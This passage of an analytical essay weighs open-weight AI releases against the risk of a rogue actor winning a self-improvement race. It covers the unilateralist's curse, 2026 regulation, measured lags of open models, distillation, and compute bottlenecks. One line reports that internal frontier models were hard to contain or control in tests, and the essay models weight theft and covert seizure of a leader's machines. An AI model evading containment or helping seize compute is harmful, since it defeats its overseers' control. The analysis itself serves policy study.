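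The curse differs from the danger of a careless or hostile developer, because it can cause harm even if everyone is careful and kind. In the mathematical model, a release has a true value *V*, which is negative if the release is harmful. Each of *N* developers estimates *V* with a random error and releases if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one developer releases is

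1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single developer would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

The most optimistic developer's release also sets the baseline against which other developers measure the risk of their own. Once that model is public, releasing a similar one adds very little risk, so developers who opposed the first release can reasonably publish theirs.

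### Can developers lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do this, and the table compares them for four developers, using the same bell curve. The true value is −1 for the harmful release and +1 for the beneficial one.

| How the four developers decide | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of a beneficial release |
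|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 50% | over 99.9% |
| They follow the average of their estimates | 2% | 98% |
| Each releases only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Three wait for an estimate above 1, and the fourth follows its own | 21% | 98% |

Sharing estimates works best in this example, because the errors tend to cancel out. But competitors may not want to share, or may not know who else has a similar model. The information might be dangerous, for example if it explains how to misuse the model. People can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

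Developers who can't communicate can each be more cautious. A developer's decision matters only if nobody else would release, so each asks what the release is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group. If developers initially think a release is as likely to be good as bad, the best cut-off is an estimate of about 1 for four developers and 0.54 for two. To calculate this, a developer needs to know roughly how many others there are, and few people make decisions this way. The value of a release is also hard to express as a single number. One developer that ignores the rule can more than double the chance of a harmful release, as the last row of the table shows.

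The remaining remedy is to let somebody else decide. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer may keep believing that a release would be good while deferring to the group. They jokingly suggest letting the tallest person decide, which would remove the group's bias towards acting but leave everyone dependent on one person's errors. They recommend deferring to existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone. For example, after two studies that some feared would help people develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information.

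AI has fewer institutions of this kind. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed that biotechnology and computer security already had established procedures for deciding when to restrict publication, while AI researchers were still asking who should make such decisions and how. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the 2013 model of the AI race, thought the lack of such institutions made the unilateralist's curse serious. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argued that institutions often make the curse harmless in ordinary life. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little damage, because years of testing follow. The curse is worst for technologies that are new, poorly regulated, or carry a small chance of disaster. He thought future AI would be all three, though the AI of 2016 was not.

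Deferring to others does harm when they are wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that others bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody from doing something. A few closed companies could easily use it that way against an open competitor. Under the model of the curse, developers also have less reason to conform if most releases are beneficial, which is plausible for the AI models opened so far. In that case, developers who follow their own estimates almost always reach the right result, while cautious ones sometimes hold back something useful.

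The curse also works in reverse. If a release needed everyone's permission, the most pessimistic person would decide, and the group would release too little. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A regulator that had to satisfy every company and ministry before allowing a release would probably keep many harmless models closed.

Real developers often use the same tests, so their errors are similar and the curse is weaker than in the model. But they also gain customers and prestige from a release, which gives them a motive to believe it is safe and makes the curse stronger.

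### What the law says

Laws could take this decision away from individual developers, but as of December 2026 the main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation about general-purpose models. It exempts free and open-source models from some of this, unless they are powerful enough to count as posing a "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must also assess and reduce the risks. Neither law has a general ban on publishing weights. In June 2026, Zhang found that government bodies had recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but had no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them.

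China governs open releases largely through guidance. Its standards body TC260 recommends that developers work with open-source communities on clearer rules for disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties, according to Tse and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies also made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

The US government has encouraged open models, including through the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin wants the government to go further and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He opposes banning open weights because other countries would then depend on Chinese models, but he reports that some safety experts expect a ban soon.

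A bill in Congress could have a similar effect for the strongest models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Because the ban depends on a system's traits, it would presumably cover open-weight models as well as closed ones, but it would be much harder to enforce for an open model that people had already downloaded.

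## Does openness speed up AI and narrow the leader's margin?

Openness could speed up every developer without changing the leader's margin, or narrow that margin while slowing the whole field. Bostrom's objection depends mainly on the margin narrowing, so evidence about the pace of AI can't settle it.

### Free ideas, and who pays for new ones

If ten laboratories each spend $10 million working out the same training method, nine of them are paying for something that already exists. If the first had published it, the others could have spent their combined $90 million on something new. The discoverer can still use the method after sharing it, which is why economists call ideas *non-rival* goods.

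Nathan Lambert traces one example in the Interconnects article *Kimi K3*. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a design that helps a model handle long texts efficiently. They built on earlier published work, and academics did much of the development. By mid-2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were using related designs in their newest models. Moonshot says K3's new architecture and better training recipe together get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as its previous generation did.

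But a company has less reason to fund research if it can't profit from the results. Bostrom considered a law or custom that pushed every developer to publish. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that monopoly profits make products more expensive now but fund later discoveries, so such a rule could slow research. Companies would still have some incentives to do it. Copying takes time, which gives the discoverer a brief head start, and a company can give away software to sell consulting. It may also do original research to keep its staff good enough to understand everyone else's. Bostrom couldn't say whether the rule would speed up progress overall.

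He was more confident that a single laboratory speeds up progress by publishing more than is good for its profits, because its rivals keep most of their incentives. He limited this claim to theory and better methods, and excluded products that compete directly with commercial ones. In one economic model he cited, a philanthropist who gives inventions away drives out so much commercial research that growth slows. Open-weight models compete directly with commercial products, so publishing papers might speed up AI while publishing weights slows it down.

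### Dean Ball's argument that open weights slow the frontier

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against open weights in a post on 17 July 2026, just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in things like data centres (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He was surprised that people who want faster AI were so enthusiastic about them. When others challenged him, he said that open models get AI into people's hands about as quickly as closed ones do but slow the development of better models, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

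In a June essay excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball explains that a new model earns good margins for only a few months before it falls behind the frontier and competitors force prices down. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until a free equivalent appears. It recovers its cost if its lead lasts six months, earning $1.2 billion, but if the lead lasts only four months it earns $800 million, and investors who expect that loss won't fund the next model.

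Lambert, who has built open models, replied that Ball "is right" about investment. He expects the closed laboratories to have less profit to reinvest and more trouble raising money, though he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will still be among the most valuable companies. But he welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities while cheap open models spread the benefits.

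If they are both right, openness gives the world more time to prepare, whereas Bostrom feared it would speed up AI. But it doesn't give the leader more room to pause. The leader would reach the final stage later, possibly with less money and a smaller margin.

Other replies reject Ball's premise. *Open-source communism* compares weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft gave away without trouble raising capital, because the value was in what people built around them. The comparison is weak because a programming language costs far less to make than a frontier model, and neither company depended on selling languages. Nvidia's open letter cites a better precedent, open-source software, which now runs most of the internet although many people once thought software would advance only under tight company control. But volunteers can't train a frontier model in their spare time,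 as they can write software. The investor Tunguz argues that competition usually speeds up innovation, and points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models.

Open weights also don't push prices to zero, because whoever runs a model has to pay for every answer it produces, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains. Tunguz found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing the weights lets better-equipped companies serve those customers instead.

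Some companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But the AI boom has continued. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Investment might have grown faster without open competitors, so these figures don't refute Ball's argument.

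### How far behind are open models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks for people with ten years' experience. They also ran models ten times each against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The researchers estimated the gap by comparing the open models' release dates with those of closed models that had done equally well.

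In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, then probably the strongest open model. CAISI statistically estimated each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solved, first for hacking alone and then for mathematics, science and programming as well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts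 back from an open model to the first public closed model with the same score.

The table also includes an October result for GLM-5.3 from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
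| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

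AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much stronger the best closed models were, though it doesn't give a lag in months. On The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so with 20 of the flaws on average.

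These results don't show a clear trend. The gap measured by AISI narrowed after 2025, but the one measured by Epoch AI grew slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. K3 caused great excitement, but thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reports that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the line that earlier Chinese models had followed. Open models have kept pace with a very fast-moving frontier, but it isn't clear that they are catching up.

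The measured lag also depends on how researchers count it. Suppose an open developer releases a model every four months, and each one is two months behind on the day it comes out. The lag grows from two months to six before the next release, so it averages four. A headline about the release would give the lag as two months, while Epoch AI's daily method would give four. Epoch AI also counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled test scores. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, Epoch AI's own estimate of four months would become six.

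Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can train for them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI used its own private programming test, which asks models to rewrite a program in another language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on this test and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 80%, although the two were almost level on public mathematics problems.

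### Is the lead long enough for a safety pause?

Bostrom's example of safety work that takes six months falls within AISI's range of four to seven months for the lead over open models. A developer with a four-month lead that paused for six months would resume two months after open models had caught up, while one with a seven-month lead would still be one month ahead.

However, AISI measured hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A rival that wants to build self-improving AI needs to be good at AI research, and nobody has measured the gap in that ability in the same way.

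The measurements also describe the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A developer deciding whether to pause needs the second figure, which is a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview provides one test of such forecasts. AISI saw a huge jump in hacking ability when the model appeared in April 2026, and in July it couldn't predict whether open models would match it. By September, five months after the model was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

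Even an accurate forecast of when a follower will catch up wouldn't show that it could overtake the leader. A company that catches up by imitating the leader's products will have nothing new to imitate once the leader stops releasing new ones. It would have to make the next discovery itself, which could take much longer than four months, so the pause might be safer than the measured lag suggests.

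But the leader's closest rival is usually another closed company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and they score 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither company had shared its weights with the other. Openness can add more competitors a few months behind, but it isn't why these two are so close, and without any open models each could still pause only very briefly before falling behind the other.

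### The models that nobody outside has seen

The lags in the table are between open models and closed ones that the public could use. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

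The closed companies may therefore be further ahead of open developers than the table suggests. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open developer releases an equal model as soon as it is ready, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Open developers sometimes wait too, but usually for less time in the cases outsiders can see. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for about a week and a half before the date it had promised for the weights. Axios didn't say how many months ahead the internal models are, and outsiders can't test them to find out.

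If Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models back, neither gains much of a lead over the other. But both could gain time relative to everyone else, partly because outsiders can't learn from using those models.

### How followers catch up

Openness is only one of the ways a follower can catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close behind. They can make their own discoveries, copy other people's, or learn from the leaders' finished models.

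Followers such as DeepSeek have invented more efficient designs and training methods. But Epoch AI doubts that followers make discoveries faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying can be quick even when the inventor keeps most of the details private. Seven months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had nearly reproduced it from limited public information. Several laboratories built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Launching a product reveals that it works, even if the company keeps the code secret, and people are then willing to spend much more on finding out how.

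Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral AI, while others have moved from universities to the richest laboratories. Epoch AI therefore doubts that staff movement favours followers much.

A follower can also use *distillation*, in which it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion weights, that model scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 84%, but it solved only 29% of harder competition problems, compared with 80% for R1.

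Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, works even when the stronger model's weights are private. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Google says somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods, according to Fast Company Middle East. A developer that sells its model's answers to the public can't prevent this by keeping the weights private, but it can watch for suspicious customers and block them.

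Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get by with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distillation probably isn't the main reason for the performance of Moonshot's K3, the most impressive recent open model. Ball and Lambert disagree about whether open weights are good for the world, but both think distillation explains little of K3's performance. Lambert gives more credit to Moonshot's researchers, and adds that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next big advance.

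Nobody has worked out how much of the catching-up comes from openness. One clue is that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which they wouldn't need to do if published papers gave them a complete recipe. Another is that the gap has averaged about three or four months since 2023, while the leading companies have published little about how they train their best models. If their papers had been the main thing keeping others close, the gap would probably have widened. But followers may have made up for the missing papers in other ways, such as distilling more or sharing more among themselves.

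### What the leading laboratories still publish

The leading companies still publish safety reports and some research, but they disclose much less than they did in 2015 about how they make their strongest models. Epoch AI's database has no figure for the computing power used to train GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and it marks its entry for GPT-5 as speculative. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives only a "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's first reasoning model.

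Chinese developers now publish more of the technical detail. Moonshot described K3's attention design in an earlier paper, and its launch post says the model uses 16 of its 896 specialised parts at a time. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the official open-source definition asks for. Lambert reports that Anthropic spends billions of dollars on data, so training data may be one of the most valuable things to keep secret.

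Bostrom assumed that openness would spread the leader's discoveries to its rivals, but today the most detailed publications tend to come from companies that are behind, and the leaders read them. A leader that publishes nothing can combine its rivals' discoveries with its own, while the rivals have to guess at its methods from its products. Some published ideas also help the leaders more. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a larger share of computing power in bigger training runs, so a company with more computers gains more from it. Openness by the followers could therefore leave the leader's margin unchanged or even increase it.

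## Do ideas or computing power decide who self-improves first?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read the published research, but few people have a data centre. Whether this lack of computing power would stop a rogue actor depends partly on how self-improvement would begin. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started debating that question in 2008.

### One project or many

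Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he thought one AI would end up far smarter than anything else. Hanson expected gradual change across many projects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, when people improved many technologies over decades and each invention helped someone else with the next.

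Hanson and Yudkowsky debated publicly at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. In the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson says they disagree less about how fast AI might eventually improve than about "how local that rate of change might start". He argued that steady progress in self-improving software wouldn't put one team far ahead. A team could pull away only with an insight that made it vastly better than everyone else at self-improvement, and he thought such insights were rare because innovation is usually a few good ideas and many details. His example was Eurisko, a program that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, concluded that it had too little knowledge.

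Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had since spent years putting knowledge into another program, Cyc, which hadn't taken off either. He suspected that intelligence is like a phone number, where dialling 90% of the digits correctly doesn't reach the person at all. A project could have nearly all the pieces of a self-improving AI and still get few results until it found the last one.

The two views have opposite implications for sharing. If Hanson is right, a rogue actor that downloads everything still needs many further improvements, which other people are also finding. He pointed out that Silicon Valley companies accept that departing employees will leak their secrets, because they gain from other companies' leaks. He thought secrecy was worthwhile mainly for technologies with a strong and immediate military use.

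If Yudkowsky is right, publication may bring many teams within one insight of a winning system, and whoever finds that insight leaves the others behind. He told the audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. A rogue actor could adopt the same plan.

Hanson also thought it mattered which of the necessary technologies was ready last. He was discussing computer copies of human brains, which require scanning a brain, modelling its cells and running the result on a computer. If scanning came last, he expected a big consortium to pay for the first scan once it was cheap enough. If modelling came last, it would be harder to predict when someone would succeed, which he considered more disruptive. The same is true of AI in general. Large, visible projects have an advantage if the last step requires a lot of money,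 but a small team has a chance if it requires a new idea.

Scale has so far mattered more than Yudkowsky expected in 2011, when he doubted that anyone would build AI by throwing "warm computers at the problem". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, and that the leading AI supercomputers now have more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. The last missing ingredient could still be an idea rather than more computing power.

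### Self-improvement without new chips

If AI needed better chips to improve itself, takeoff would probably be slow, because chip factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether progress could keep accelerating on existing chips. They assumed that AI systems do all AI research and find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers.

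They explain the idea with a simple model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling requires more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The speed of later doublings depends on how many more papers they require.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if they triple each time | Time taken | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Time taken |
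|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers triples, the difficulty of the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If the number rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, the model then implies infinite progress after eight months.

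Eth and Davidson summarise this balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without new chips. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a year. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and just under 8 days. *r* must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

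Past research gives rough estimates of *r*. Epoch AI estimated it at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of solving planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These analyses leave out some kinds of progress, such as models gaining entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4.

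They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year, which may explain some of the progress. They put the chance of an accelerating, software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, if chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

An explosion of this kind can happen on existing chips, but its speed depends on how many a group has. In the table's accelerating case, a group with a thousandth of the hardware could run only a thousandth as many AIs, so every doubling would take a thousand times as long, and the eight months would become about 670 years. A high *r* therefore mostly speeds up takeoff for whoever has the most hardware when AI takes over the research, and doesn't in itself favour small groups.

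### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether a laboratory with many more researchers, human or artificial, could manage without more experiments. They write the speed at which algorithms improve as

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

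Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms so far, *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour and θ is a constant. If φ is above 1, ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel waste some of their effort. *F* combines computing power and labour, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for experiments, and an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which is the same condition as *r* > 1 in another notation. If σ is below 1, adding labour without running more experiments eventually produces no further progress. An explosion then requires φ alone to be above 1. In that case human researchers would cause one without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

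They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so the change in how much computing power and labor a company used shows how readily it swapped one for the other.

The answer depends on how computing power is measured. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. An estimate based on raw computing power gives a σ of 2.58, which means they replace each other easily. But a discovery made on a small model may not work on a big one, so a second estimate instead uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

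Neither result is very secure. Both rest on 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. In one of their checks, they calculated the price of computing power differently, and the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line.

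An outsider has a better chance of catching up if small experiments are enough, because brilliant people with modest computers could then make important discoveries. If experiments have to be large, open weights and clever staff can't make up for a missing data centre. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which is some evidence that small experiments can be informative. But AI systems that do research also need computing power, so an outsider who relies on them would be short of labour as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as three separate possible bottlenecks, and a small group would face all of them.

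### What METR found at Anthropic

AI already speeds up AI research at the leading companies. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

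METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

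METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, meaning 80% of the extra speed, not of all the progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

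An estimate from July supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

A doubling of speed doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because AI assistants would make researchers faster even if progress later slowed down. One year of data can't settle the important question of whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its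 own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had said it might meet imminently.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public lacks some of the best evidence on whether computing power will limit self-improvement. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic also had a reason to make its progress look fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

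The redactions are some evidence that ideas matter as well as computing power. If only computing power mattered, Anthropic would lose nothing by publishing its methods. It evidently believes that some developers could use them. But those developers probably have large data centres of their own, so the redactions are little evidence of whether a small group could use the same information.

### Who has the computing power

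Researchers usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips it would take to match the peak operations per second of the chips being counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this is only a rough measure, since other things about a chip matter besides its peak speed.

The record for computing power in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It was about 80,000 H100-equivalents then and had reached 300,000 by June 2025.

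Even a large state project can have far less computing power than the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. It would have been roughly the largest in the world in August 2024, but by November 2026, Epoch AI put it at only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger uses about 18% as much electrical power as Colossus 2 to provide that capacity, mainly because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

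These figures imply that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A thousandth of that is about 1,200, which would be worth around $90 million at Horinger's cost per unit. A rich criminal organisation or a medium-sized company could afford that, but a "guy in a garage" couldn't. A single machine with eight H100s has less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

### A race for the last idea

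Suppose AI does all the research, and each group finds new ideas at a rate proportional to its computing power. An outsider has the same model as the leader and has read the same papers, but has a thousandth of the leader's computing power. If one idea is missing, the outsider has a 1 in 1,001 chance, or about 0.1%, of finding it first.

If two ideas are missing and neither side shares anything, the outsider has to find both before the leader does, and its chance of doing so falls to about 3.5 in a million. With five missing ideas, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

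Publication greatly multiplies a secretive outsider's chance of self-improving first, but the chance remains small. If five ideas are missing and the leader publishes each one it finds except the last, the outsider's chance rises from less than one in a trillion to about 0.2%. In the earlier example, where a rogue team had a tenth as many human researchers as the laboratory, the same publishing policy gave the team a 20% chance. The chance is lower here because AI replaces the human researchers, so the outcome depends on hardware, and the gap in hardware is far wider than the gap in headcount.

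There could be many such outsiders, though. If a hundred of them each have a thousandth of the leader's computing power, the chance that one of them finds a single missing idea first is about 9%. If five of the hundred are rogue actors, the chance that a rogue actor finds it first is about 0.5%.

The example also assumes that a thousand times the computing power produces ideas a thousand times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for duplicated work, which means doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If the rate grew only with the square root of computing power, the leader would be about 32 times as fast as the outsider, and with one idea missing, the outsider would have about a 3% chance of finding it first. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste less effort than human ones, because copies of an AI can coordinate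 more easily.

### What would change the result

A discovery that greatly reduced the computing power needed to train or run AI could let a small group catch up with the leader, if the group made the discovery and kept it secret. If the leader had it too, the leader would still be a thousand times as fast, but the small group might now have enough computing power to build something dangerous on its own.

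There may be room for such a discovery. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many. The brain estimate is rough, but it suggests that learning is possible without a giant data centre.

Theft could also help a rogue actor. If it stole the leader's private weights, it would have the leader's best AI researcher but could still run only a thousandth as many copies. If it instead secretly took over 1% of the leader's machines, it would have eleven times the computing power it started with, and its chance of finding one last idea first would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

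The rogue actor might be a state. A government with 7% of the leader's computing power would have about a 6.5% chance of winning the race for one idea, which is too high to ignore, and it could combine several data centres. Chips are the main limit on China, the leading rival to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times the amount of memory for AI chips that all of China can supply that year.

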